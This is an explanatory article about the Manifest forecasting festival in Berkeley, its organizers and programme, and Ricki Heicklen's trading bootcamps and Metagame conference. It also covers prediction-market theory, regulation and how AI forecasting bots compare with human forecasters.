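# Ricki Heicklen and the Manifest Forecasting Conference

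## What Manifest is and who organizes it

Manifest is a yearly festival about forecasting and prediction markets, held since 2023 at Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley, California. It runs from Friday afternoon to Sunday night. The schedule includes talks by invited speakers, along with workshops, games and discussions run by ticket holders.

Ricki Heicklen has hosted sessions at Manifest and built other events around it. She traded US equities at the firm Jane Street for two and a half years and enjoyed teaching trading "way more", as she said in the Complex Systems podcast interview *How the Smart Money teaches trading with Ricki Heicklen*. By July 2025, when she returned to the podcast for *Think like a trader, with Ricki Heicklen*, she had her own trading-education business, Arbor.

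A prediction market is a market in contracts that pay out if some event happens. Suppose a contract pays 100 if it rains on Saturday and nothing if it doesn't, and its price is 30. If the chance of rain is 30%, the contract pays 0.3 × 100 = 30 on average, so a buyer breaks even. A trader who thinks the chance is 50% expects to make 0.5 × 100 − 30 = 20 per contract and has reason to keep buying, which pushes the price up. Traders who think the chance is below 30% push the price down. This is why people read a price of 30 as a 30% chance of rain. The estimate is rough, because traders with more money can move the price further.

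Prices also move with the news. In June 2024 Kalshi (2024), an exchange where such contracts cost real money, reported that its traders saw just over a 20% chance of Elon Musk leaving Tesla that year. The figure dropped to 8% after Musk claimed a comfortable lead in a shareholder vote.

Manifold, the website that started Manifest, runs mainly on play money called mana. The ticket page for the second festival, Manifest (2024), offered 10% off to anyone who sent the festival's account 20,000 mana. The organizers have also run markets on their own guest list. The home page for the third festival, Manifest (2025), listed sixteen notable guests with a market price next to each name, and readers could bet on whether that person would attend. An archived copy shows the values a market reaches once everybody knows the answer, with fourteen guests at 100% and two at 0%, the writer Michael Lewis and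 Kalshi's co-founder Luana Lopes Lara.

### How it began

Austin Chen, one of Manifold's three founders, went to a meetup at Lighthaven on 6 May 2023 for readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten. While there, he thought a conference at the same venue would be "pretty easy", as he recalls in Manifold's *The recipe for a festival with a median score of 10/10*, his notes on the first Manifest. According to LessWrong, a forum for people who want to reason better and who often call themselves rationalists, the campus dates from 2023 and is run by Lightcone Infrastructure, which also runs the forum. Chen asked Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, whether a conference was possible. The first Manifest opened twenty weeks after the meetup.

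For most of those weeks the organizing team was two people working in their spare time. Chen had taken on Saul Munn, a college freshman, on the basis of two video calls, and calls it one of his best bets ever. David Chee joined when the event began to outgrow the original plan, though Chen is not sure he ever formally asked him to. Chen also credits the venue, writing that "Manifest only happened because Lighthaven existed." He thinks the best part of any conference happens in the corridors, and Lighthaven is mostly nooks and corners where a few people can sit and talk.

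Chen wanted Manifest to be an event he would like to attend himself. He described it as "Halfway between EAG and Vibecamp", which he explained as "Intellectual, but also fun." EAG is EA Global, the main conference series of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Vibecamp is a festival for people who know one another largely from Twitter.

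Manifest also differed from EA Global in who could attend. EA Global screens its applicants. Chen did not get in the first time he applied, according to *Manifesting Manifest* (2024), a review of the second festival by Rachel Weinberg, an organizer who is Chen's colleague and wife. She lists "all people should be invited" among the principles he takes unusually seriously. The first announcement, *Forecasting Festival hosted by Manifold*, was addressed to everyone in the forecasting, effective altruism and LessWrong communities, and invited anyone reading it. Students and employees of forecasting organizations got in free.

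On the first home page, Manifest (2023), Manifold said it wanted a festival because its team loved the forecasting community and wished to give it a physical place to gather. The company also had something to gain, since the page listed the chance to meet the Manifold team among its few reasons to come.

### Four editions

Dashes in the table stand for what is not known.

| Dates | Hosts | Planned attendance | Reported attendance |
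|---|---|---|---|
| 22–24 September 2023 | Manifold | – | 250 |
| 7–9 June 2024 | Manifold and Manifund | 500 to 700 | about 600 |
| 6–8 June 2025 | Manifold and Manifund | – | – |
| 12–14 June 2026 | – | 500 to 650 | – |

Manifund, the co-host from 2024, is a charitable funding platform that Chen and Weinberg co-founded.

The 2023 figure of 250 is fairly reliable. The organizers gave it on the next year's home page, Manifest (2024), and Ben Pace (2024), who was on the venue's side, mentioned a 250-person event the year before when answering a question about the wifi in *LessOnline (May 31—June 2, Berkeley, CA)*. The 2024 figure is less certain. Weinberg describes a 600-person festival, but also recalls expecting 500 people in the days before it opened. Kalshi, which sponsored both festivals, wrote that attendance had doubled, which would make it about 500. A reasonable estimate is 500 to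 600, but all of these numbers come from people with a stake in the event. The 2026 range is only what the organizers expected two months beforehand.

The score in the title of Chen's notes calls for similar caution. The median answer on the 2023 feedback form was 10 out of 10, but only about three in five attendees (152 people) filled it in, and people who had a wonderful weekend were probably more likely to respond.

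Manifest's stated focus has changed more than its size has since 2024. In 2023 it was a "forecasting festival", and its page for that year described the average attendee as an economist, statistics student, stock trader or similar. The 2024 home page kept to forecasting and prediction markets, but that year's online schedule used the broader phrase "predictions, markets, and mechanisms". By 2025 the slogan was "forecasts, markets, and novel ideas", and "novel ideas" could cover almost any topic.

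Weinberg says the 2024 wording was an attempt to be more honest, because the first festival had advertised itself as being about forecasting and then "covered a bunch of other random stuff". She could count a talk on the future of genomics as prediction and one on discount rates as markets, but she found no heading for a debate between the philosopher Agnes Callard and the economist Robin Hanson on humanist and scientific culture. A member of the LessOnline team who attended the 2023 festival gives a similar account in *Some thoughts on LessOnline* (2024), recalling a common theme of making predictions and perhaps winning imaginary money. Beyond that, "any topic was fair game", though the festival's slogans took two years to reflect this breadth.

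The fourth edition went further in the same direction. *Im attending Manifest 2026!*, a post by a prospective attendee named Grace, describes a festival that began with prediction markets and became "an annual excuse to treat curiosity as a serious hobby". The organizers' invitation joked that the markets were a cover for seeing old friends and meeting favourite writers, and promised well-curated attendees and clear community guidelines. Tickets were still on open sale, but that is less welcoming than telling every reader of an announcement that they are invited.

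Ticket sales and sponsors fund Manifest, and many of the sponsors are forecasting or prediction market companies. Kalshi sponsored the first three festivals. Its rival Polymarket was the headline sponsor in 2025, and the publishing platform Substack was also among the top sponsors that year.

### LessOnline, Summer Camp, Manifest

Since 2024, Manifest has been the last in a series of events at Lighthaven. It follows LessOnline, Lightcone's gathering of rationalist bloggers and their readers, and the days between the two weekends are called Summer Camp.

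The first Manifest, in 2023, led to LessOnline and the summer camp. According to *Some thoughts on LessOnline*, the festival left its author feeling "wholesome and excited" in a way that conferences had not for a long time. Manifold then returned to Lightcone to discuss a second festival and suggested a summer camp before or after it. Lightcone decided to hold its own related conference, LessOnline, the weekend before the festival, with the camp in between. LessOnline was meant to be a kind of family reunion for the blogs that LessWrong grew out of, with 200 to 400 people and a schedule that attendees would write.

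In 2024, Manifest was the last of three events held back to back. LessOnline ran from 31 May to 2 June, Summer Camp began on 3 June, and Manifest opened on the afternoon of 7 June. One ticket could cover all ten days. Campers shared desks and meals during the day, and the evenings had fireside chats, karaoke and games. Pace, who announced LessOnline, said about 100 people had bought tickets for the camp alone. He expected 20 or 30 to live on the campus through the week.

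The events shared a site but were run separately. Pace writes of "both our teams", one for LessOnline and one for Manifest, each with its own weekend. It was less clear who ran the camp between them in its first year. Manifest's home page called it "Manifest Summer Camp", while Pace described it as something the two teams offered together. In 2025 the camp became Arbor Summer Camp and ran from Monday 2 June to Friday 6 June, with morning and afternoon classes that included a trading bootcamp with Heicklen as one of three instructors. For 2026 the organizers dropped the Arbor name and scheduled LessOnline for 5 to 7 June, the camp for 8 to 11 June, and the start of Manifest for 12 June.

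The separation matters when crediting people for Manifest, because someone can do a lot of work at Lighthaven in early June, for Lightcone or the camp, without helping to run the conference.

### The organizers, year by year

Chen counts himself, Munn and Chee as the three co-organizers for 2023. Rachel Shu and Brooke Bowman also helped. Shu was an experienced videographer who already knew prediction markets and the campus. Bowman was the chief executive of Vibecamp, one half of Chen's formula. She started as the community contact and took on whatever else was needed when things got busy.

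In 2024 Manifest's home page listed Weinberg, Munn and Chen as the team, and Kalshi thanked the same three after the event. Weinberg had attended the first festival but wasn't on its core team. For the second, she built the website, wrote to attendees, coordinated slots with speakers, and wrote the scheduling app from scratch because she thought the alternatives were bad. She was 21 and Munn was 20. She describes Munn as the first to notice when something is about to go wrong, and as someone who starts a two-minute timer in the middle of a meeting so that everyone can think about what they have forgotten.

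Weinberg writes that once the doors opened, volunteers, caterers, videographers and masters of ceremonies did nearly everything, while the core team of three wandered around looking for problems and found few. She thanks fourteen volunteers by first name and says there were many others. The published lists therefore name the people responsible for the festival, a much smaller group than those who worked on it.

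Manifest's home page lists the 2025 organisers as David Chee (head organiser), "Rachel" (lead organiser, with no surname given) and Chen (adviser). Rachel could be Rachel Shu, who worked on the 2023 festival, or Rachel Weinberg, who worked on the 2024 one. The contact address began with "rachel" in 2024 and "rach" in 2025, which is weak evidence that she is not Weinberg but doesn't settle the matter.

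No team list for 2026 is known. Prospective speakers wrote to an organizer called Winter, who also posted the festival's announcement. Chen is the only person named in each of the first three years, and by the third he had moved from organizing to advising.

Heicklen is on none of these lists, and no known post by her or the organizers credits her with organizing Manifest. The closest thing to a credit is at the end of Weinberg's review, where she thanks "the Lighthaven team, in particular Ronny, Ehssan, Oli, Ben, Ricki, and Ray" among those who helped make the 2024 festival happen. "Ricki" is very likely Heicklen, since the name is uncommon and *Some thoughts on LessOnline* describes her as looking into a "Trade School" for that year's Summer Camp. But Weinberg lists "Ricki" with the people who ran the venue and thanks the core team, "Saul and Austin", separately.

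## What Heicklen did at Manifest and the events around it

Heicklen studied computer science at Princeton, interned at Jane Street before her final year and joined the firm as a trader after graduating. She told Complex Systems that the summer internship was her favourite part of the job "by far". Jane Street taught interactively, which was new to her after four years of lectures.

After leaving the firm, she tried several things for about three months each. One was teaching trading to high-school students at the Atlas Fellowship programme. Her students were quick but knew no finance, so she kept revising the course to fit them, and she didn't charge anyone for it. She thinks such courses are rare because the people who could teach them earn more by trading, and their firms don't want to spread the skill. She also thinks a book is no substitute, because people learn trading by doing it with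 a teacher nearby.

### June 2024

It is not known whether Heicklen took part in the first Manifest in 2023. In 2024, before Manifest opened, she organized a puzzle hunt at LessOnline with Rosie Campbell and Phil Parker. Seven other people made the puzzles, and five engineers worked on the hunt.

In the hunt's story, a fictional AI named Agendra Gloria Ingram, whose initials are AGI, had built a model of Lighthaven that gave it power over the real campus. The venue's staff had taken the model apart, and the AI needed humans to reassemble it. Players solved seven giant puzzle boards, each of which opened a lockbox containing a link to a LessWrong post. Using the posts together, players learned to listen for some missing lyrics at a concert on Saturday night. The lyrics were "all ef", "bet" and "yud", which sound like the Hebrew letters alef, bet and yud. Those letters also stand for the numbers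 1, 2 and 10, and 1210 was the code to a bedroom door. The bedroom had a secret way to the attic where the model was kept. The players then spent nineteen hours recovering four miniature buildings that belonged on the model.

Heicklen had five entries on the Manifest schedule the next weekend. On Friday evening she and Dave Kasten led an informal Shabbat service in the garden. In their listing, they asked for help making up a minyan, the quorum of ten for Jewish communal prayer, and called Kasten's attempt to fit a traditional hymn to a newer tune "an unqualified failure". At noon on Saturday she ran Speed Friending, a half-hour session for meeting as many people as possible. That evening she hosted ninety minutes of lightning talks, in which each speaker had two minutes to talk about any topic.

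On Sunday she ran the costume contest without a co-host. The plan was to hold a half-hour workshop on getting a better costume for the same effort, then announce a theme and give participants an hour to build a costume from the available supplies. Judging would take place at the afterparty.

She also opened a Manifold market titled "Who will win the Miss Alignment costume contest at Manifest 2024?", according to Accrue's *Ricki Heicklen*, a listing of her markets. The contest's name is a pun on misalignment, the term for an AI system pursuing goals its makers didn't intend. The market drew 36 traders and a volume of 425,000, almost two thirds of the total volume for all sixteen of her markets. The volume was almost certainly in mana, though Accrue marks it with a dollar sign.

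Heicklen also hosted the afterparty, with Aella, a sex researcher and writer. It started at eight, and the campus opened to the public for free at nine. The party was for the whole festival, so the organizers evidently trusted her with more than a side-room session. They ran the closing ceremony themselves.

### From a free class to a company

Between the two weekends, Heicklen taught a trading bootcamp at Summer Camp. In her second interview with Complex Systems, she recalls that the camp's organizer, whom she doesn't name, was looking for events, knew she ran bootcamps and asked if she wanted to run one there. She remembers answering, "Sure, whatever. I don't care." If her memory is right, she contributed to the 2024 camp but somebody else was in charge of it.

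Patrick McKenzie, the podcast's host, invited her to talk about the bootcamps at around the same time, and she gave him the same answer. The puzzle hunt was taking up most of her attention, and she gave neither decision much thought. Then listeners began to ask when the next bootcamp was and how they could pay for it. She ran her first paid bootcamp that August, and by June 2025 there had been six. She credits the interview with launching Arbor, and the timing supports this, since she had never charged for a class before it came out.

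Her first pricing scheme used a complicated exponential formula. She now advises against this because people who want to learn quantitative trading are quick to distrust a price they can't understand. She switched to a flat fee, which had reached about $2,000 by mid-2025.

Scene Wiki's *Ricki Heicklen* preserves notices from the blog Astral Codex Ten, including one for the November 2024 bootcamp, when the price was about to rise from $1,350 to $1,550. The notice quotes Heicklen's warning that "this will not make you rich" and would do little for a résumé. The blog's author wondered who would pay over $1,000 out of an abstract passion for the subject, and asked any reader who went to report whether anyone else had turned up.

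Most of the people who came were in their twenties and thirties, and many came because a friend had enjoyed it. One former student called it "Disneyland for nerds" and persuaded all his housemates to go. Others wanted jobs in trading. Heicklen used to discourage them, but some of her students have since received internships or full-time offers at trading firms. She doesn't claim much credit, because many people who sign up are already well placed to get those jobs.

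A former trader at SIG, a firm known for training its own staff, advises readers in Moontower's *A Jane Street Alum Teaches Trading* to ignore anything that calls itself a "trader bootcamp", except Heicklen's. His praise is for the interview, though, and he doesn't mention having attended a class.

### How the bootcamp teaches

Students start trading as soon as they walk in, before anyone has explained the rules. Each begins with 2,000 clips, the bootcamp's play money, and tries to finish the four days with as many as possible. They trade by calling out prices, and later through an electronic exchange, where they can write bots to trade for them. On the last night they spend their clips at an auction of goods and services that students offer one another.

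In the first market, the people in the room, usually about a dozen, trade on the total number of siblings they have. They take turns around the circle, and each person must either improve on the best price to buy or sell or accept a price somebody else has offered. If the total is 5, someone who bought at 4 makes one clip and someone who bought at 20 loses 15.

A typical student remembers that families have about 2.3 children, subtracts one to get 1.3 siblings per person, and multiplies by twelve to get roughly 16. A student with four siblings should estimate higher, at about 18, because they know that one of the twelve people is well above average. Once trading starts, someone who keeps buying probably comes from a large family, so the others should raise their estimates. At one bootcamp, some students made money because they had heard Heicklen mention her number of siblings on the podcast,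 and she has since stopped telling people how many she has.

Some of the lessons are accidental. In November 2024 one of the bootcamp's own bots, Alice, was supposed to buy 50 shares, but its code never checked whether it had already bought them, so it kept buying 50 more. The one person who knew how to stop the program was busy talking to a team of students, and it took three people to find him and bring him back. By then the exchange had given away 75,000 clips, one and a half times the total that a typical class of 25 students starts with.

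Heicklen then told the class about Knight Capital, a real trading firm that also suffered from a bug. She drew practical lessons too, such as giving each bot a separate account with only as many clips as its owner can afford to lose. She was most interested in how rarely students who see strange prices suspect the exchange. They assume that they have misunderstood the game or that another player has unusual information.

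### Adverse selection

If Heicklen could teach a new trader only one thing, it would be adverse selection, which means that the trades you are offered tend to be worse than average because the other side chose to offer them. This happens even when your own estimate is sensible.

Suppose an item is equally likely to be worth 40 or 60. Its average value is 50, so you offer to buy it for 48 and expect to make 2. Half the potential sellers know what the item is worth, while the rest don't and toss a coin to decide whether to sell.

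Now imagine meeting 80 of these people, each with an item of their own:

| True value | Informed people who sell | Uninformed people who sell | Items you buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 30 |
| 60 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 10 |

You end up with 40 items, 30 worth 40 and 10 worth 60. Their average value is (30 × 40 + 10 × 60) / 40 = 45. You paid 48 for each, so you lose 3 per item on average. Your estimate of 50 was right for the items in general, but the ones people were willing to sell you were worth less on average.

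The size of the problem depends on how many sellers know more than you do. If a fraction *f* of them are informed, the items you buy are worth 50 − 10*f* on average. A bid of 48 breaks even when a fifth of the sellers are informed and loses money when more are. In the original example, you can still trade as long as you bid less than 45.

Heicklen tells students to have an explanation for why a good trade is still available to them, which is also her answer to the objection that, if she were right, nobody should ever trade. They may have got there first, or the other side may want something different. For example, when her students choose between classes, those who mainly want the teacher's attention do well by taking whichever class the others didn't choose.

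She applies the idea far outside finance in *Adverse Selection*, a planned sequence of essays on LessWrong. The first essay lists everyday cases. An empty carriage on a crowded subway train probably has something wrong with it. A restaurant with free tables at seven in the evening is likely to be worse than the full one next door. If you win an auction, everyone else thought the item was worth less than you did, or at least bid as if they did. When she parks in New York, she waits until she sees someone pulling out and asks why they are leaving. More than once, drivers have told her that parking there was about to become illegal.

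In the essay's original title, Heicklen claimed that if you get to make a trade, it isn't all that great. Some readers objected that this is false of most trades. People who buy a gallon of milk are usually glad to have it, and shops sell it to everyone at the same price. Heicklen replied that she meant only that trades are worse than they look before you account for adverse selection, and she changed the title. Her point holds for parking spaces and auctions, where people compete for a limited supply, but much less for milk, because the shop isn't choosing to sell you the carton that everyone else turned down.

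Other readers objected more narrowly to her use of the term "adverse selection", which economists normally use for markets where buyers and sellers have different information, as when an insurer can't tell which customers are likely to fall ill. Nobody is selling the empty subway seat, so the example doesn't fit that definition. Heicklen's broader definition covers any opportunity that other people have had a chance to pass up. That makes it less useful for studying insurance, but both definitions lead to the same practical advice, which is to ask what the others know before accepting.

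### Arbor Summer Camp

In 2025 Arbor Summer Camp, which shared a name with Heicklen's company, offered about a dozen courses, called branches, to around 300 people. Aella taught a course on running surveys, and the camp included a tabletop exercise about the future of AI. Chen and McKenzie helped lead a group for startup founders.

Heicklen taught the trading branch with David Holt and Ross Rheingans-Yoo. It ran from Tuesday to Thursday and cost $2,500, according to Arbor Summer Camp's *Trading Bootcamp*. Most of the other branches were far cheaper because nobody had taught them before and the organizers wanted feedback more than profit. The organizers joked that anyone who worried the low prices were a sign of adverse selection could take the trading bootcamp.

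One of the cheaper add-ons to the camp was a short experimental workshop from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches techniques for clearer thinking. It cost $750 on top of the $450 camp fee, while CFAR's usual workshops had cost $3,900. CFAR later explained that it came because one of its instructors had noticed that the camp was looking for sessions. Heicklen had come to teach at the camp in much the same way a year earlier.

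The 2025 camp's website lists no overall organizer, but several things suggest that Arbor ran it. The best evidence is in Arbor Summer Camp's *Branch Incubator*, an invitation to a four-day course for new branch leaders held just before LessOnline. The organizers offered a template based on what they had "figured out over the past year", along with the help they wished they'd had for their own first bootcamp. This fits Arbor, which had held its first paid bootcamp nine months earlier. The organizers would also assign each branch an "Arbor Apprentice". The camp's philosophy was also Heicklen's, including her phrase about needing to feel an idea "in your bones".

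Arbor therefore very probably ran the camp, and Heicklen probably had some say in how. But the website lists her only as a trading instructor, and in her interview that month she describes the camp only as the place where her latest bootcamp took place. Arbor's team was growing by then, and someone else on it may have been in charge.

Her role in Manifest itself is less clear for 2025 than for 2024. She opened a market on which Manifold users would attend, and it drew 104 traders, more than any of her others. Speed Friending was on the programme again. The organizers list it among the 2025 highlights in their 2026 announcement, but they don't name its host or mention Heicklen. No role for her in the 2026 festival is known. Her clearest connection to the 2025 festival is through a conference called Metagame, which Manifest listed as a silver-tier sponsor.

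### Metagame

Metagame was Heicklen's own conference on game design, held at Lighthaven from 12 to 14 September 2025. About 250 people attended, and early tickets cost $500. The conference grew out of the bootcamps, where inventing the trading games had been one of her favourite parts of the job. She first defined a game as any immersive experience where the players' choices affect the outcome, until her wife pointed out that this included war and excluded the card game War.

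The conference was run as a game between an orange team and a purple team. Each attendee joined one on arrival and got a T-shirt in its colour, and over the weekend the teams fought for control of parts of the campus. Attendees had designed many of the contests. McKenzie spent about 300 hours building a computer role-playing game, and the first player to win it would gain their team the park where he had given his talk. He announced a purple winner, but reversed the result after finding that an orange player had won 30 minutes earlier.

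To connect the games, the organizers told each designer how large an advantage one team had earned elsewhere, on a scale from none to large. The designer then had to tilt the game so that a small advantage would turn even odds into about 60/40 and a large one into 80/20. At the end the designer reported which team had won, and ties were not allowed. Because Heicklen had each game report only a winner, a team could lose at most one territory to a broken game. If each game had awarded points instead, a player who found a way to score infinitely many would have wrecked the whole weekend.

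Other parts went wrong, as she explained to McKenzie in *Narrative, mastery, and character bleed in games, with Ricki Heicklen*. She had expected a set of 17 linked Sudoku puzzles to last about a day. The orange team finished them almost at once because one or two people solved them all, but the web developers assumed there was a bug and cancelled the results. A handful of testers can show how long a puzzle takes an ordinary player, but when one solution counts for a whole team, the time depends on the fastest of more than a hundred people.

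The secret team headquarters had the opposite problem. Finding one required puzzle pieces from four different people's bags. The first four people to manage it had a wonderful time, but the room was a poor place for the team to meet because many of their teammates never learned that it existed. An election for "Sovereign of Metagame" caused the most argument. The organizers had partly encouraged trickery, and players stole voting tokens and fooled front desk volunteers into handing over pieces. Some attendees felt that the result, which helped decide who played in the final, wasn't fair.

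Heicklen also scheduled too much. She had expected 250 people to spread evenly over five simultaneous sessions, and forgot that many would be resting, playing something else or recovering from a night of puzzles. One of the most popular things at the conference was a 25-foot crossword she had bought online for $15. A volunteer hung it, with some pencils, along the route to the food trucks, and by the end of the weekend passers-by had filled in every square.

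## How the programme is made and what it covered

Sessions at Manifest are either talks that the organizers arrange with invited speakers or sessions that ticket holders add in open slots. For the 2026 festival, Manifest promised a schedule of rooms and times that anyone could fill in. People who wanted to join the speaker line-up or needed help with an event wrote to the organizers first.

Austin Chen favoured the open slots because of Future Forum, an earlier event he had helped to run. In his notes for Manifold, he wrote that his main lesson from it was that "attendee-run stuff was awesome" and that organizers should make it easy, because "people can be more creative than you can be." He also learned there that speakers' biographies build excitement beforehand. To fill the venue for the first festival, he still spent about 70% of his preparation time contacting people and pleading with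 them to come.

Manifest's 2024 schedule included a fireside chat between the statistician Nate Silver and Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten. Sy Etirabys offered a conversation in which people earned tokens by sitting and spent them to talk, with the warning "I have never tried this, it may be bad." Brendan Hurst listed the deduction game Blood on the Clocktower fourteen times. The organizers didn't label the sessions they had commissioned, so the exact share is unknown.

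With so many open slots, good sessions overlap. People who went to a debate on pausing AI missed a fireside chat with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, Kalshi's office hours, Heicklen's Speed Friending and a session on clicker-training friends. Nobody vouches for the quality of attendees' sessions. The organizers put "High session quality and variety" first on their list of things to improve in 2026.

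### From too little betting to too much

On the day the first Manifest opened, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates prediction markets in the US, refused to let Kalshi offer election markets. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 10/30/23* (2023), Pratik Chougule, who leads a lobbying group for the markets, told the festival that officials feared having to decide who had won an election. If people had money on the result, election fraud would also be a kind of financial fraud, and the CFTC would have to deal with it. Alexander thought this was far-fetched, because a contract could pay out based on whether a named source certifies a candidate as the winner, and traders would account for the chance of fraud.

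By the second festival, the CFTC had proposed banning real-money election markets. Jeremiah Johnson hosted a panel with Maxim Lott and Peter Hammon on the politics of the ban and how the markets might become legal. According to an attendee's account in Economist Writing Every Day, *Woodstock for Nerds*, Kalshi's co-founder Luana Lopes Lara didn't expect the rule to go through, but said that if it did, Kalshi would have to take down its Oscar and Grammy markets too.

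Her optimism was justified. After Donald Trump returned to office, the CFTC's interim leadership dropped its appeal against Kalshi and began praising prediction markets as "an important new frontier", according to White. The Intercept's *Prediction Markets Have a Lock on the Midterms* (2026) describes how prominent Kalshi and Polymarket were in the midterm elections by October 2026. The legal fight had moved to the states. In August a federal appeals court ruled that Nevada could enforce its gambling laws against Kalshi's sports contracts, Fortune (2026) reported.

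Early speakers had worried more about demand. In 2023 the economist Robin Hanson compared prediction markets to steam engines, which existed for centuries before anyone found the right first use, pumping water out of coal mines. He suggested that the first use for prediction markets might be hiring, with managers betting on which candidates would later get good evaluations. In 2024 he said the field's biggest question was why demand was so low. Javier Prieto's talk that year was titled "Forecasting has not taken off. What should we do about it?"

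Much of the demand, when it came, was for sport. Kalshi told Fortune (2026) that its trading on the 2026 World Cup rose from $6.67 billion by 22 June to $24.2 billion by 14 July. This trading has little to do with hiring managers, but about three quarters of Kalshi's visitors don't trade. Some of them presumably come to read the odds, which is closer to what Hanson hoped for.

In 2023, speakers at Manifest were trying to work out how to get people to use prediction markets. By 2025, the discussion had changed. One panel discussed whether trading and gambling had gone too far in the US, and Kalshi's Noah Sternig gave a talk on the company's internal drama.

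### Whether the prices can be trusted

While the 2024 panel discussed the ban, Phil Hazelden hosted a session in another room called "CMV: prediction market theory is weak" (CMV stands for "change my view"). He thought that some things people want to do with prediction markets won't work, for reasons he called theoretical and "nonrigorous". He admitted that he hadn't checked whether anyone had already solved the problems, so he offered his argument as a challenge to the believers in the room rather than a finished case.

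Interest rates can push a prediction market's price below the probability traders believe. Suppose everyone thinks an event a year away is 97% likely, and a contract pays 100 if it happens. If a savings account pays 5%, nobody should give more than 97 / 1.05 = 92.4 for the contract, so the price suggests a 92% chance that no trader believes. In his talk on discount rates, Byrne Hobart made the general point that a price reflects the return traders require as well as what they expect to happen. Lopes Lara said Kalshi was considering paying interest on long-term markets, which would reduce the gap.

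A different problem is that prices for very unlikely events can stay too high. Suppose a contract costs 3 and you think the chance is 2%. To bet against it, you put up 97 and get back 98 on average, a profit of about 1%. Few people will bother. Alexander noticed this on a dating site that Manifold launched in 2023, where users bet on whether two people would stay together for six months. He estimated that about 400 mana would make him the top match for Aella, at 20%.

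Prediction markets also need someone to make trading worthwhile. James Grugett, another of Manifold's founders, was hopeful about this in his 2024 talk, *The Future of Prediction Markets*. He wanted people who create popular markets to earn money from the fees. He described a user who put 50,000 mana into a market on whether SpaceX's Starship would survive re-entry, so that traders always had something to trade against. The user closed the market before the flight. Otherwise, people watching the launch could have bought the right answer and taken his mana, a severe case of the adverse selection that Heicklen teaches. The user made a profit worth $1.40, and Grugett thought the same method would work on a much larger scale.

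For questions too obscure to attract that much trading, Grugett suggested that whoever wants the answer should pay for it. He had spent 10,000 mana on a market forecasting how many people would use Manifold each day in July.

Play-money markets did surprisingly well against real-money ones in the 2022 US midterms, even though real money should make prices more accurate by giving traders more to gain from correcting a mistake. Stephen Grugett, Manifold's third founder, said at the 2024 festival that this might be a coincidence. He had lost mana betting that Polymarket would be more accurate. He was right to be cautious, since the races in one election tend to move together, and a site that slightly favours the party that does well will get many of them right at once.

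Tom Bennett of Futuur, a prediction-market company, had much more data. He compared the accuracy of play money and real money on more than 9,500 markets that Futuur had run over six years, all of which offered both. Futuur had opened a market on which would prove more accurate, and Bennett saved the result for his talk because he planned to settle that market on stage. The outcome is not known. Even a clear difference in accuracy might have had a cause other than the type of money, such as one currency attracting more traders.

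### Betting on the festival itself

Like Bennett, Michael Wheatley took bets on his own session, telling the story of a historical event while his audience bet on how it would end. Before a comedy night, people could bet on which topics would get a laugh. In their 2026 announcement, the organizers promised a crowd betting mana on a wrestling match between strangers.

The best-known of these markets were on the 2025 guest list, which Manifest introduced with the line "They told us they're coming - bet on whether they will!" The archived figures, fourteen guests at 100% and two at 0%, show only who came. You would need the prices from before the festival to judge the traders' accuracy.

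One way to measure accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average of the squared gaps between each forecast and what happened. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If traders had given all sixteen guests a 90% chance of coming, they would have scored (14 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.9²) / 16 = 0.11. If they had given the fourteen who came 95% and the other two 40%, they would have scored about 0.02, which is far better. The archived page would be the same in both cases.

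You also can't learn much from only sixteen guests. If each had the same chance of coming, fourteen arrivals would be unsurprising whether that chance was 80% or 95%. These were fairly easy forecasts, since every guest had already said yes and could bet on their own plans.

Abigail Donahue presented a better test at the 2024 festival, from her senior thesis. She grouped markets by their probability and calculated a margin of error for each group. If the prices are accurate, about 70% of the events priced at 70% should happen, but checking this requires a lot of markets.

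### The AI sessions of 2024

AI was part of Manifest from the start. Isabel Juniewicz and Matthew Barnett gave talks on AI forecasting in 2023, and by 2024 AI made up a large share of the programme. Ben Mann of Anthropic spoke about the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which assigns models to AI Safety Levels based on tests of what they can do. He discussed how these tests and safety measures can inform predictions about when AI will transform the world.

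Joshua Clymer said it is hard to predict an AI system's effect on the world from its score on tests of this kind, and wanted forecasters to help.

Holly Elmore of Pause AI and Brian Chau of Alliance for the Future debated whether to slow down or speed up AI development, and also planned to look for points of agreement. Their positions were clearer than those of the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the streamer Destiny, whose 2023 debate Alexander called "awful" because the two couldn't find anything to disagree about.

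Alexander joined Josh Rosenberg of the Forecasting Research Institute and the facilitator Misha Glouberman to discuss why people disagree so much about the risk from AI. The institute had run a tournament and a separate project in which people with opposing views tried to persuade one another, but hardly anyone changed their mind. This is awkward for forecasters, who pride themselves on doing so. One likely reason is that people get no feedback along the way on a forecast about human extinction, unlike one about next month's election, which soon proves right or wrong.

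Owain Evans, an AI researcher, asked what would happen if you trained a language model only on text written before 2019 and then asked it about Covid-19 or the war in Ukraine. An ordinary model's training text already includes the answers, so you can't use past events to test how well it predicts. With an early cutoff, you could test a model on thousands of old questions at once. Evans also considered a 1900 cutoff, to see whether the model could reinvent quantum mechanics, though there would be far less text to train it on.

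Metaculus, a site where people submit probabilities without trading, chose to wait for real events. Deger Turan and Tom Liptay announced $120,000 in prizes for the best forecasting bots and helped attendees start building one. At the same festival, Danny Halawi said that language models were becoming competitive with human forecasters but not yet superhuman.

### Where AI forecasters stand now

In early July 2026, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that AI systems were now among the best forecasters. Two comparisons of AI systems with skilled people largely support his claim.

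In the Metaculus series, a team of the best bots forecasts the same questions as ten people Metaculus calls its Pro Forecasters. The bots can't see the Pros' answers. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability they gave the actual outcome to the probability the Pros gave it. If the bots said 70%, the Pros said 80%, and the event happened, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7 / 0.8), or about −13. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well.

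The bots' average scores come from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*:

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

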